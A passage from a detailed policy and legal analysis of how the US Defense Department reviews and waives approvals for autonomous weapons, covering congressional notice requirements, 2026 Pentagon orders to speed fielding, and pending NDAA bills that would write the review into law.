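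The Pentagon does not appear to have said publicly how it classifies either kind of drone, or whether anyone reviewed them. A cheap new weapon used in a war seems well suited to an urgent-need waiver, but these drones may not have needed a review or a waiver. A drone that flies to coordinates a person has entered is semi-autonomous, however far it travels alone, while one that searches an area for its own target would need the review or a waiver.

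The Army's plans would make LUCAS harder to classify. Trevithick and Altman (2026), in *The Army's Plan For Employing LUCAS Kamikaze Drones Against Its Adversaries*, describe units launching it over long distances at targets such as enemy warships. Because a warship moves while the drone is in flight, either someone has to send the drone updates or it has to find the ship itself. It could find the ship itself and still count as semi-autonomous if an operator had selected a particular flotilla, which is one of the directive's examples of a specific target group. It would count as autonomous if it were ordered to hit any warship in a stretch of sea.

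Two days before the first LUCAS strike, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that the department had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. He was arguing with Anthropic, an AI company that refused to let the military use its models in fully autonomous weapons. Horowitz told Schneider, in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, that the US military has had autonomous weapons since the early 1980s, including the Phalanx, a ship's gun that can target incoming missiles by itself. Parnell's statement therefore can't be literally true, and he presumably meant attack weapons with no person involved. That would fit a semi-autonomous LUCAS, but his statement was about intentions and doesn't show what anyone had reviewed.

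The March 2026 edition of the Congressional Research Service (CRS) briefing on autonomous weapons no longer includes the line that no weapon is known to have gone through the review. It says instead that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing such weapons or already had them. CRS did not explain the change, which may mean only that it no longer wanted to vouch for the earlier statement. A month later, CRS's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) noted that there was no publicly known use of a frontier AI model in an autonomous weapon. In July, Tan wrote in Just Security that no report described the United States deploying a fully autonomous weapon for attack, though the department had not directly denied doing so. Tan also mentioned that Project Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis, could eventually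 produce such a weapon.

### Avoiding the review without a waiver

A program can avoid review by the three senior officials without a waiver from the deputy secretary. The simplest way is to leave the choice of targets to a person. After bad press about ATLAS, the Army revised its advertisement to promise that the system would comply with the directive, and insisted that a human would always make the final decision to fire. Breaking Defense noted that the Army had changed the wording but not the program. As the Army described it, ATLAS helped a gunner aim and needed no senior review.

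Anduril's Altius drones are semi-autonomous because of procedures and settings, which a military service can change much faster than it can build a new drone. Allowing an Altius to choose its own targets in an attack would require the review or a waiver, but people outside the program would be unlikely to notice the change.

The semi-autonomous category includes homing missiles that no human supervises after launch. In an example Horowitz gave Schneider, a pilot who believes there is an enemy radar ahead fires a missile, which switches on its seeker after a certain distance, detects a radar and destroys it. Horowitz said the radar could be on top of a school or a hospital. The missile still counts as semi-autonomous under the 2012 definition, which Allen quotes in his CSIS article, because crews follow procedures that make it likely that the only targets within the seeker's reach when it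 switches on are those an operator selected. The Harpy does much the same thing at the end of its flight, but its operator knows less at launch, because it waits for a radar to start transmitting and nobody has selected that radar in advance.

Some weapons are clearly autonomous but exempt from the review. In 2019 the Army was starting to field active protection systems, which are miniature missile defenses that fit on a tank. These were new autonomous weapons, yet Smith could still truthfully report that no weapon had needed the review. Human Rights Watch points out that the directive also does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which is outside the Pentagon and has played an active part in the use of armed drones.

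The senior review exists for weapons that take the choice of target away from people, so a service that leaves the choice with an operator is doing what the directive encourages, and it would be unfair to call that evasion. Its troops then may not use the weapon's full abilities, a limit that a waiver would not impose. But a waiver requires a decision by the deputy secretary and now a notice to Congress, whereas a service can classify a weapon as semi-autonomous through its ordinary paperwork. In a borderline case, such as a swarm hunting tanks that have scattered, a service in a hurry has good reason to read "specific target group" broadly rather than request a waiver.

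### What the silence shows

For most of the period since 2012, the deputy secretary could have granted a waiver without the public learning of it. The directive does not require anyone to publish waivers, at least part of the review process is classified, and officials will not comment. The absence of public reports is therefore little evidence that no waivers were granted.

The lack of public reports is somewhat better evidence that the United States has not used autonomous attack weapons on a large scale, because many soldiers, contractors and enemies would have seen them. But witnesses often cannot tell whether a person or the weapon chose the target. In 2021 a United Nations report described the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, attacking retreating forces in Libya without a data link to its operator. According to Just Security, some analysts concluded that the drone had acted fully autonomously,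 which its manufacturer disputes.

Critics of the waiver can't point to a case of abuse, and defenders can't point to restraint. A record of no waivers would show restraint only if some weapon had needed the review and the deputy secretary had left the requirement in place. If no weapon ever needed the review, the deputy secretary has never had to decide whether to waive it.

The Pentagon could publish yearly totals of reviews and waivers without naming a weapon, as Smith in effect did in 2019. Officials may prefer to keep rivals guessing. Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, said that "we want our adversaries to wonder what’s behind the black curtain". Stuart Russell, an AI scientist at Berkeley who campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons, cited the remark to Breaking Defense and doubted that adversaries would take the Pentagon's word about its intentions. They might instead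 judge a program like ATLAS by what it could become.

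## The duty to tell Congress of each waiver

Since December 18, 2025, the Secretary of Defense has had to tell Congress in writing of each waiver under the directive. The duty comes from section 1061 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026, the yearly law that sets defense policy. Section 1061 added a new section 130g to title 10 of the US Code, which governs the armed forces. (Title 10 now has two sections with that number, and the one on waivers comes second.)

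The U.S. Code's *Notification requirements for waivers issued under Department of Defense guidance* (2025) covers "any waiver" under the directive or a successor directive, so a waiver of only one of the two approvals counts. The Secretary must notify the armed services committees and the defense appropriations panels of both chambers within 30 days after the date of the waiver. Each notification must give the reasons for the waiver, describe the weapon or technology, and state how long the waiver is likely to last. It must be unclassified, but the Secretary may attach a classified annex.

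The department must now put its reasons for a waiver in writing within a month, which the directive itself does not require. The duty falls on the Secretary, although the deputy grants the waiver, so the decision must at least formally reach the head of the department.

### How the duty came about

Congress first required notice of changes to the directive itself. Section 251 of the fiscal year 2024 act gives the Secretary 30 days to tell the defense committees of any change, describe it and explain the reasons, according to the Congressional Research Service. That duty would apply to a rewrite of the waiver clause and to the update that President Trump ordered in NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security. Because section 251 covers only changes to the directive's wording, a deputy secretary could have waived the review for many weapons without Congress being told.

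A year later, with officials still silent about reviews, Congress asked how the Pentagon was applying the directive, as DefenseScoop's *Congress to require rundown from DOD on approvals and deployments* (2024) reported while the bill was pending. The text that became law is in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066*, part of an online archive of AI legislation. It requires a yearly report from December 31, 2025 until the end of 2029, with four lists of lethal autonomous weapons:

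- those that senior officials have approved under the directive, with dates;
- those that have received a waiver of the senior review, with dates;
- those still under review;
- those that failed to win approval.

The second list already covered waivers, but Congress might not learn of a waiver granted in January until the end of December, and the list would include only the weapon and the date.

Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, proposed the faster notice in July 2025. Her amendment appears in the House Armed Services Committee's *Chairman's Mark En Bloc #2* (2025), a package of amendments. Committees vote on such packages as a whole and normally fill them with amendments that both parties' leaders accept, so her proposal probably met little resistance.

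The full House passed the provision on September 10 as section 1065 of *House Bill 3838* (2025). The Senate committee's bill, the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), listed no counterpart in its table of contents. Leaders of the two armed services committees negotiated a common text without a conference committee and released it on December 8, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. The president signed the act on December 18.

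The negotiators kept nearly all of the House's wording but placed it in title 10 of the U.S. Code, whereas the House had written a freestanding section. That section would have bound the Secretary just as firmly, but officials and committee staff can find a rule more easily in the Code than in an old defense act. Neither version had an end date, so the waiver notices will outlast the yearly reports unless Congress extends those reports.

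The negotiators also amended three of the four lists in the yearly report to cover legal reviews, which the House bill had left out. Under the final text, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*, the Pentagon must now list any lethal autonomous weapon that has received a waiver of "any legal review" under the directive. The amendment doesn't settle whether the 2023 waiver clause lets a deputy secretary waive a legal review, because requiring the Pentagon to report such a waiver doesn't authorize one. But the negotiators evidently thought it possible enough to require reporting.

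### A weapon fielded two days after its waiver

Suppose the deputy secretary waives both approvals for a new attack drone on January 4, 2027, and the Army gives it to combat units two days later. The department expects to need the waiver for six months.

| Date | Event | What the committees must have received |
|---|---|---|
| January 4 | The deputy secretary grants the waiver | Nothing |
| January 6 | Units receive the drone and can use it | Nothing |
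| February 3 | The 30 days run out | The reasons, a description and the expected duration |
| July 4 | The expected six months end | Nothing more, unless the deputy secretary issues a new waiver |
| December 31 | The yearly report is due | The drone's name and the date of the waiver |

The Army could use the drone in combat for 28 days before the Secretary had to tell anyone in Congress, and a short air campaign might be over by then.

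The committees could not stop the drone on February 3 either. Section 130g gives them no veto and imposes no waiting period. It also doesn't make the waiver depend on the notice, so the waiver would presumably stand even if the Secretary sent the notice late or forgot to send it. Congress could pass another law to ban the drone or cut off its funding, but the president could veto it, and legislation is slow. Section 1061, an uncontroversial paragraph in a bill that Congress passes every year, took five months from committee to signature.

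Congress's remaining tools are questions, briefings and hearings. These can be effective because the same committees write the department's budget and its yearly policy law. A deputy secretary who expects to defend a waiver to them has some reason not to grant a weak one. How much they can ask depends partly on what the notice contains. It must give the department's reason for wanting the waiver, but it need not mention unfinished tests, known faults or restrictions on use. A draft amendment by Representative Jill Tokuda, which the House Armed Services Committee (2026) published in May, would have made a waiver conditional on a report on monitoring and on reducing the risk of errors.

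It is reasonable to notify Congress after a waiver is granted, because waivers exist for emergencies and a waiting period would defeat their purpose. For waivers of acquisition law to obtain vital equipment, Congress first required notice 30 days in advance and a year later accepted notice ten days afterwards, according to Wifcon, a website on federal contracting. But urgency is a poor reason to wait a month after the waiver, because a letter to four committees doesn't delay a weapon, and the deputy secretary should already know the reasons on the day of the decision.

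The 30-day delay does much less harm if the waiver comes early in a weapon's life. If the deputy secretary waives the approval before development, engineers may still need many months to build the weapon, and the committees will hear of the waiver long before any unit receives the weapon. The delay does the most harm when the weapon already exists, either as a prototype or as a fielded drone that needs only new software. A commander with an urgent need is likely to ask for such a weapon.

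### Waivers that outlast their forecast

Section 130g sets no maximum duration for a waiver. The Secretary must report only the "anticipated" duration, and the text does not rule out "until further notice" as an answer.

In the example, whether Congress gets a second notice depends on how the deputy secretary wrote the waiver. If the waiver expires on July 4, the Army needs a new one to keep using the drone, and that requires a new notice. If it has no expiry date and the six months were only an estimate, the Army can keep using the drone without any further decision or notice.

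Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) single out this weakness in *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI. The yearly reports don't fix it, because each one after the first covers only the time since the last. A waiver from January 2027 would appear in the report for that year but could be left out of later reports while the drone stayed in service. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold suggest that Congress require an update whenever a waiver runs past its expected end, and regular updates on waivers with no end date.

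Congress has accepted tighter limits on other Pentagon waivers. The contracting rule *237.173-4 Waiver*, which concerns contractors who interrogate detainees, lets the Secretary waive a prohibition for 60 days and renew the waiver for another 30. It requires the Secretary to notify Congress within five days. Sixty days would probably be too short for a weapon that troops have to learn to use, but a longer limit with a renewal would still force someone to decide again whether to keep the waiver.

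### Unclassified does not mean public

The Secretary sends the notice to the committees and has no duty to publish it. Congress could have required publication. Two sections after the waiver notice, the House bill required a yearly report on drug cartels and directed the Department of Defense to post the unclassified part on a website. The waiver section had no such requirement, and the negotiators didn't add one.

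Requiring an unclassified notice still has some value because members of Congress can discuss it openly and a committee could release it, which they can't do with a classified annex. But the Secretary decides what needs to go in the annex, and the text sets no minimum for the unclassified part. The letter might name the weapon and explain the emergency, or it might give little more than a date and refer the committees to the annex for everything else.

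### Weapons and waivers the law does not reach

The duty to notify Congress applies only to waivers, so a service that classifies its weapon as semi-autonomous or exempt has nothing to report, even if it stretched a definition to do so. No one has to send Congress the paperwork on exemptions either. To see it, a committee would need to know about the weapon and ask.

Since the change on legal reviews, the yearly reports might include a few of these weapons. Exempt weapons still need a legal review, and the Pentagon must now list lethal autonomous weapons that are undergoing a legal review or have failed one. A new automatic gun for defending ships could appear in a report while lawyers are reviewing it. Once they cleared it, it would drop off the lists, because the list of approved weapons covers only approvals by senior officials. Section 1066 doesn't define "lethal", so the Pentagon has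 some choice about what to include, and none of the four lists covers semi-autonomous weapons.

Section 130g doesn't cover waivers of buying or testing rules, because those waivers have their own legal basis and notice rules and don't lift the senior review. It is less clear whether the section covers a weapon that the Secretary orders into service without invoking the directive's waiver clause. The Secretary could do this because the senior review is the department's own rule rather than a statutory requirement. Such an order would in substance be a waiver, and the committees would surely argue that they should have had a notice. Read literally, though, section 130g applies only to a waiver "under" the directive.

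Another gap is that section 130g requires the 30-day notice for waivers under any successor "directive", while section 1066 requires the yearly report to cover waivers under any successor "document". If the Pentagon moved its rules on autonomous weapons into a memorandum or a manual, a waiver would still belong in the yearly report, but a lawyer could argue that the 30-day notice no longer applied. Congress probably just carried over the House's phrase in section 1061, even though that section also amended section 1066. Committee staff would at least learn of such a move, because section 251 requires the Secretary to report changes to the directive.

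The Pentagon could also widen the exemptions so that fewer weapons need a waiver. Congress would get one explanation of the new text but no notices about the newly exempted weapons.

### Notices and reports so far

No notice under section 130g has become public. Basumallik and colleagues mentioned none in July 2026, though they listed waivers among the things to watch. The deputy secretary may not have granted any waivers since the law took effect, or the committees may have received notices and kept them private.

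The yearly report is different, because the Secretary must submit it even if all four lists are empty. The first was due on December 31, 2025. The department has not published it, and no one has publicly confirmed that the committees received it. The Congressional Research Service described the requirement in March 2026 but did not say whether the report had been delivered.

That first report should be the most revealing of the series. It had to cover "all relevant time periods", which on a natural reading go back to 2012, so the committees could have learned from it whether a waiver explained the Pentagon's 2019 statement that no weapon had been required to undergo the review. But the Secretary decides which periods are relevant and could have started with the 2023 reissue. The second report, due on December 31, 2026, covers the year in which US forces first used the LUCAS drone and one-way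 attack sea drones against Iran. The Pentagon must list the waiver if the deputy secretary waived the senior review for either weapon after the first report.

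## The 2026 orders to field autonomous weapons faster

The 30-day notice to Congress applies only to waivers that officials grant under the directive. In 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and President Trump issued several orders to get AI and drones to troops sooner. In one, Hegseth gave a new Pentagon board the power to waive many kinds of department rules. None of the orders made public so far abolishes the senior review, but they put more pressure on the officials who run it.

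### The Barrier Removal Board

On January 9, Hegseth sent commanders and senior officials a six-page AI strategy for the Department of War (2026). He described military AI as a race and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which in AI research usually means how closely a system's behavior matches what people want from it.

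The strategy lists seven lead projects. One of them, Swarm Forge, pairs combat units with technology companies to try out new ways of fighting with AI. These experiments need no senior approval. Hegseth wants another project, Open Arsenal, to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". If a weapon needs senior approval, even two quick approvals would be hard to fit into that time.

Under the heading "Wartime Approach to Blockers", Hegseth told officials to eliminate whatever slows experiments and fielding. The obstacles he listed include testing and certification, as well as contracting, hiring and data sharing, and he wanted officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". He also ordered the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board "with authority to waive non-statutory requirements", meaning rules set by department policy, not by an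 act of Congress. The board can pass other obstacles up for immediate resolution. Hegseth said in a January speech, quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, that these would go to the deputy secretary.

The senior review fits the description of a non-statutory requirement because no act of Congress requires it. Congress has added reporting duties, but they don't make the review itself a legal requirement. Read literally, Hegseth's order would therefore let the board set aside the senior review of an AI weapon without using the urgent-need waiver.

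| | Urgent-need waiver | Barrier Removal Board, read literally |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The deputy secretary | A board under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering |
| Who may ask | Any of four named officials | Not specified |
| Condition | Urgent military need | None beyond speeding up AI |
| What it can cover | The senior review | Any non-statutory requirement, including the directive's testing rules |
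| Notice to Congress | Within 30 days | Arguably none, since the waiver would not be "under" the directive |

The most important difference may be that an urgent-need waiver leaves the testing rules in force, while the board could waive them too, unless an act of Congress separately required the tests.

Hegseth probably did not mean to give the board this much power. He did not mention the directive, which already specifies who may waive the review and on what grounds, and lawyers normally let a specific rule prevail over a general one. The literal reading is also odd because it would let the office of the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering use the board to overrule its two fellow reviewers on development and then cancel a fielding approval in which it has no say.

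Other parts of the strategy support the broad reading. Hegseth told the department's chief AI office to bring all existing AI policy into line with his instructions, so he evidently expected some older rules to change. He also ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use" of the product. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* treats that order as a sign that the department would reassess its earlier restraints.

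The legal question may never need an answer, because the under secretary who set up the board can also request an urgent-need waiver alone. If a program manager complained to the board about the senior review, the safest course would be to take the complaint to the deputy secretary, who has undisputed power to waive the review. The board's monthly meetings would then be used to propose waivers. Nothing made public shows that the board has waived the senior review for any weapon or asked the deputy secretary to do so.

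### The order to update the directive

Trump ordered the update on June 5, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Section 3(a) gave the Secretary 90 days, until September 3, to issue a new version of the directive, and requires a yearly review of it. The new version must ensure "deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command and operational authorities" and fit the general policy in section 2 of the memorandum.

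Trump did not mention the senior review or the urgent-need waiver, and section 2 could support either a looser or a stricter directive. It tells agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which a drafter could cite for dropping one of the two approvals. But it also requires AI to be reliable, controllable and rigorously tested, which could also be cited for keeping the review, because that is how the department finds out whether a weapon meets the standard. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. Applied strictly, that definition would be hard for a drone to meet once it has lost contact with its operator. The 2023 version of the directive permits such a drone as long as built-in limits stop the attack.

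The phrase about the chain of command is probably aimed at AI companies. Three months earlier the Pentagon had been fighting Anthropic over limits on the use of its models, and section 2 says no company may be able to disable or alter, without the government's approval, an AI system that troops depend on. The Council on Foreign Relations, in its introduction to Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, read the memorandum as placing accountability for AI in the military chain of command and not with outside regulators. The phrase could also be used to argue against the senior review, because orders to forces in the field run from the president through the Secretary to the combatant commanders, and none of the officials who conduct the review is in that line.

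By early December 2026, three months after the deadline, no updated directive had appeared in public. Nobody can sue over the delay, because the memorandum creates no enforceable rights. As far as anyone outside the government can tell, the 2023 waiver clause remains in force, but Hegseth may have approved a new version without publishing it. The Department of Defense cleared the 2023 text for public release, but Trump did not require this for an updated version, and he ordered a classified annex to the memorandum within the same 90 days. Section 251 of the 2024 defense act would still require notice to Congress of any change to the directive.

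The yearly review, which replaces the old ten-year cycle, may matter more than the missed deadline. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that any policy on this technology could be outdated within six months. A yearly review would let officials quickly fix unclear terms, such as "specific target group" or the undefined "urgent". They could also loosen the waiver clause in any year, and a weapon that took three years to develop might be reviewed for fielding under a different checklist from the one its designers had followed.

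The drafters could limit how long waivers last, as NSPM-11 does with its exceptions for contractors, which may last no longer than a year. Section 3(a) does not require them to adopt a similar limit.

### A single manager for drones

On June 29, Hegseth put most of the military's uncrewed systems under one official. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026) covers small and medium-sized drones, most uncrewed boats, underwater and ground vehicles, swarming software and counter-drone weapons. It excludes existing major acquisition programs. The manager reports directly to the deputy secretary, and only the deputy and the Secretary have more authority over buying these systems.

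The manager also decides whether a program may enter formal development, a decision otherwise made by the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment or a service's acquisition chief. The same manager, who is responsible for delivering drones quickly, later determines when a system is ready for mass production and oversees its operational tests. Hegseth did not mention the directive or lift the senior review, so an autonomous attack drone still needs both approvals.

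The order adds one safeguard by letting the manager halt the fielding of any system, as far as the law allows. The manager could use that power against a waived weapon that turned out to be faulty, but this would delay a program in the manager's own portfolio, and Hegseth wrote in the order that "speed of execution is paramount".

Waivers may also become easier to arrange. Hegseth created an executive board, chaired by the deputy secretary, to guide the manager. Its members include the Vice Chairman, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment. Any of these three can request an urgent-need waiver and the chair can grant it, so they could settle a waiver in a single meeting. The Under Secretary for Policy, who handles requests for the senior review, is not a listed member, though the deputy secretary may add others. The board could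 therefore discuss a waiver without the official best placed to explain what the review would have checked.

The Under Secretary for Policy still leads on autonomy policy but must now coordinate any policy on uncrewed systems with the manager, which would include the update of the directive. This gives the manager, who is in charge of fielding drones, an early chance to object to rules that would slow fielding, but not a veto.

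### Delays as risks in counter-drone work

Hegseth's September 28 memorandum on counter-drone weapons, released on October 2, told the authorities that review such weapons to treat any delay as an operational risk (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). A corrected copy dated November 5 told officials to record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's counter-drone organization. Officials can still refuse a request, but a refusal now creates a record that others may hold against them, while an approval that turns out to be hasty creates no matching record of risk.

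Some of the other measures save time without removing any checks. The task force will keep a shared collection of hazard assessments and approved safety measures, so each service should not have to start its safety review from scratch. Hegseth also ordered a single process for approving software to run on military networks, to cut the wait from months to days or weeks. The process applies to systems that engineers have already tested and validated.

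The directive already exempts many counter-drone weapons from the senior review. The memorandum could matter for a weapon outside those exemptions, such as an interceptor that picks its own targets when no operator can stop it. If the three senior officials spent two months examining its tests, someone might have to report those months as a risk. Hegseth also promised that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection against drones, and the Pentagon imposed the senior review on itself.

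The November correction removed a sentence saying that a deputy general counsel for the new manager's programs would help coordinate a "fielding review". *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a footnote describes the new version as an effort to remove references to that lawyer, so the sentence may have been cut only because it mentioned the post. The Pentagon did not explain the change, and it isn't clear whether "fielding review" ever meant the senior review. Legal reviews continue, but completed ones now go to the general counsel's office through the task force's own legal adviser.

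### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On September 30, Hegseth announced a new military command for drones and robots, as Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*. A planning team called Project Agincourt is designing it, led by Owen West, who took leave as director of the Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL. In a November 30 memorandum, they scheduled the command to begin work on October 1, 2027. They also planned to talk to Congress about the command's buying powers by the end of December and to send Trump a nominee for commander by January 7, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

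Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities". A command that could both fight and buy weapons would develop, test and submit its own for review, which the services do now. It would know what its troops needed, and its engineers could correct faults quickly. But in a waiver request, the same organization would declare the emergency and vouch for the weapon, with no separate service to say that the weapon wasn't ready.

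West and Strasiser also want frontline units to have more say over what the military buys. In their October open letter, which *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) summarizes, they propose judging success by how fast a problem in the field gets a working solution rather than by paperwork milestones. They add that "urgency does not excuse imprecision". Much of the paperwork in the senior review is evidence that a weapon attacks what its operators intend.

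Congress has to authorize a new combatant command of this kind. If it does not act, West and Strasiser wrote, the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Hegseth could in principle reassign the power to waive the senior review, because it rests on department policy. Nothing reported about the plans suggests that he will. If he did, a commander might declare an urgent need and then waive the review of the weapon meant to meet it. Congress would still be entitled to notice of such a waiver, because the waiver would fall under the directive.

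### Gallego's questions and the case for trusting the military

A week after NSPM-11, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine combat veteran, asked Hegseth how the Pentagon would keep a rapid update from weakening the directive. In his June 12 letter, Gallego (2026) warned of friendly fire and of harm to civilians in countries that host US forces. Such an accident could lead a host country to close its bases or airspace to US forces. That would give an adversary a motive to cause one by manipulating a weapon the Pentagon had fielded in a hurry.

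This argument matters for waivers because resistance to enemy interference is one of the things senior officials check before a weapon is fielded, and an urgent need is most likely to arise when an enemy is trying hardest to interfere. Gallego's six questions included whether the department had assessed the danger of deliberately provoked accidents, whether it briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff working on civilian harm. He did not ask about the waiver or how many reviews had taken place. He asked for answers by June 26, and had not yet heard from Hegseth's office when NOTUS interviewed him in mid-June.

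A defense official told NOTUS in a statement that the department ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", and attributed this position to the directive. The directive contains no such rule, though Horowitz (2025) had complained a year earlier in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that Pentagon officials often cite one. Like Hicks's assurance in 2023 that a human is always responsible for the use of force, the statement does not specify which decisions the Pentagon intends to leave to people. It also doesn't address Gallego's worry about shorter testing.

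Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version of the directive as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that possible changes to it did not worry him as much, because he trusts the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys. That trust is largely reasonable, because officers have reasons to reject an unreliable weapon even if no rule requires a review. A weapon that attacks decoys wastes ammunition, and one that attacks the wrong vehicle may kill friendly troops.

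But commanders can only act on that interest if they know how reliable a weapon is, and much of that knowledge comes from tests that take time. The military had the same interest in 2003, and Patriot launchers still fired in error. The interest is also weaker for some failures than for others, since a munition that destroys every enemy launcher but occasionally hits a civilian truck may look reliable enough to a unit under fire. The officials who buy weapons also now work under orders that reward speed. Hegseth told the chief AI office to track how fast his lead projects deploy AI, but his strategy sets no comparable measure of how often the systems fail.

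In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, published a report on the Pentagon's AI projects, including weapons that recognize targets. Officials acknowledged that the projects do not always closely follow the Pentagon's own AI guidelines, according to Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. Those guidelines are separate from the senior review, and a project can depart from them and still produce a weapon that works. But the finding makes it harder to assume that programs would do an equivalent review on their own if the deputy secretary waived the senior review.

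Horowitz told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by writing into law that people remain central to decisions about the use of force.

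## The 2026 bills that would write the review into law

The senior review is required only by a Department of Defense directive. The Secretary can rewrite the directive, cancel it or order an exception to it, and could do so even if it had no waiver clause. If Congress wrote the review into law, officials could set it aside only where a statute allowed it, and only on that statute's conditions. Several bills introduced in 2026 would turn all or part of the directive into law. The most important are the House and Senate versions of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027.

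### How a statute would bind the Pentagon

The Barrier Removal Board could not waive a statutory review, because it may waive only non-statutory requirements. A statutory review would also set minimum requirements for the updated directive that President Trump ordered in NSPM-11. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, write that the Senate's text would effectively override that order. This slightly overstates the effect, because the Secretary could still rewrite any part of the directive that the statute did not cover.

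If Congress wrote the review into law, the urgent-need waiver would have much less effect. The waiver lifts requirements in the directive, so a deputy secretary could not use it to lift a similar requirement in an act of Congress. Congress would have to write a new waiver into the law, as it often does. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the Senate version of the defense act, has examples outside its section on autonomous weapons. Section 1635 restricts contracts with certain technology suppliers, but the Secretary may waive the restriction case by case after certifying in writing to the defense committees that the national interest requires the purchase. Section 1209 requires 120 days' notice before the United States reduces its forces in a NATO country, unless the president identifies a need for the immediate use of force and sends Congress a war powers report.

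Enforcement would still be weak. Few people could get a court to hear a complaint about an unreviewed weapon, so enforcement would fall mainly to the congressional committees that write the Pentagon's budget and policy laws. The change would matter more inside the Pentagon, where lawyers could object that a shortcut in the review breaks the law, rather than only that it departs from policy.

### The review in the Senate bill

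Section 1647 of the Senate bill would add a permanent section on autonomous weapons to title 10 of the US Code. According to Arms Control Today, it largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons of Delaware and Jack Reed of Rhode Island, and includes substantial parts of another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The committee's Republican majority accepted the text. Its opening provision would make it department policy to "maximize uses of autonomy and artificial intelligence capabilities" as far as practicable, with appropriate human oversight.

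The checklists mostly match the directive's, but the approvals are weaker. The directive requires three officials to agree at each stage. Under the bill, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering would verify the weapon at both stages and would only have to consult the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The Under Secretary for Policy would have no part in the decision. The Secretary could also designate someone else to verify the weapon, and the bill sets no minimum rank. In an emergency, a Secretary who expected the under secretary to refuse could pick a more willing official and would not need a waiver.

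In other ways the Senate's review would reach further than the directive's:

- It would start before prototyping, which the directive leaves free of senior approval.
- It would cover AI that helps troops confirm or engage targets in lethal attacks, even when a person fires the weapon.
- Each verification would last three years, after which the weapon would need another.
- Weapons that the Pentagon "exempted" under the directive's process would need verification too. That word arguably covers weapons with an urgent-need waiver, so they would finally get the review they had skipped, though the bill sets no deadline for it.

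The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would have to ensure that every covered weapon works as expected under realistic conditions, regardless of how the department buys it. The checklist before fielding, however, omits the test results, which the directive includes. Arms Control Today reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the director's office by two-thirds. The bill would create a central repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses, modeled on safety reporting in aviation. It would also prohibit using AI or autonomy to decide whether to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, unless another statute allowed it.

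### What would replace the waiver

The Senate bill drops the urgent-need waiver. A deputy secretary could still waive the directive's own approvals, with notice to Congress, but the weapon would need the statutory verification and a legal review coordinated with the Pentagon's general counsel. For the weapons it covers, the bill would remove doubt about whether a deputy secretary can waive the legal items on the checklists.

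But under a clause near the end of section 1647, nothing in the section is to be read as "preventing the rapid development and deployment" of military AI in a national security crisis, a military conflict or a war. This may mean only that the Pentagon can still move fast in wartime as long as someone carries out the review quickly, or it may mean that the Pentagon need not complete the review whenever doing so would delay a weapon.

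The narrower reading is better. Lawyers normally use such a sentence to resolve unclear wording, not to cancel a plain duty, and sections 1209 and 1635 show that the Senate's drafters know how to write a real exception. Still, a Pentagon lawyer could defend the wider reading during a war, and it would be much looser than the waiver it replaced. No designated official would have to make the decision. The Pentagon would not have to make a finding, set an end date or notify Congress, because setting the review aside this way would not be a waiver under the directive. The strikes on Iran in 2026 would arguably have met the condition.

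Suppose the commander in the earlier example wants the loitering munition within 60 days, and the deputy secretary waives the directive's two approvals on day five. Under the Senate bill, the Army would still need a signature from the under secretary or a designee before it started work, and another before troops received the munition. The second signature would come after the day-50 test in which the munition mistook fuel trucks for launchers, but the checklist would not require the signer to look at that test. If the Army relied on the wartime sentence instead, it would not need either signature.

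The bill also says the whole section is meant to be temporary, until the technology matures enough to need less direct oversight. It sets no end date and doesn't say who decides when that has happened.

### Weapons the Senate bill would exempt

The bill lists ten categories of exempt systems:

- operator-supervised weapons that intercept sudden or massed attacks, if they select equipment and not people;
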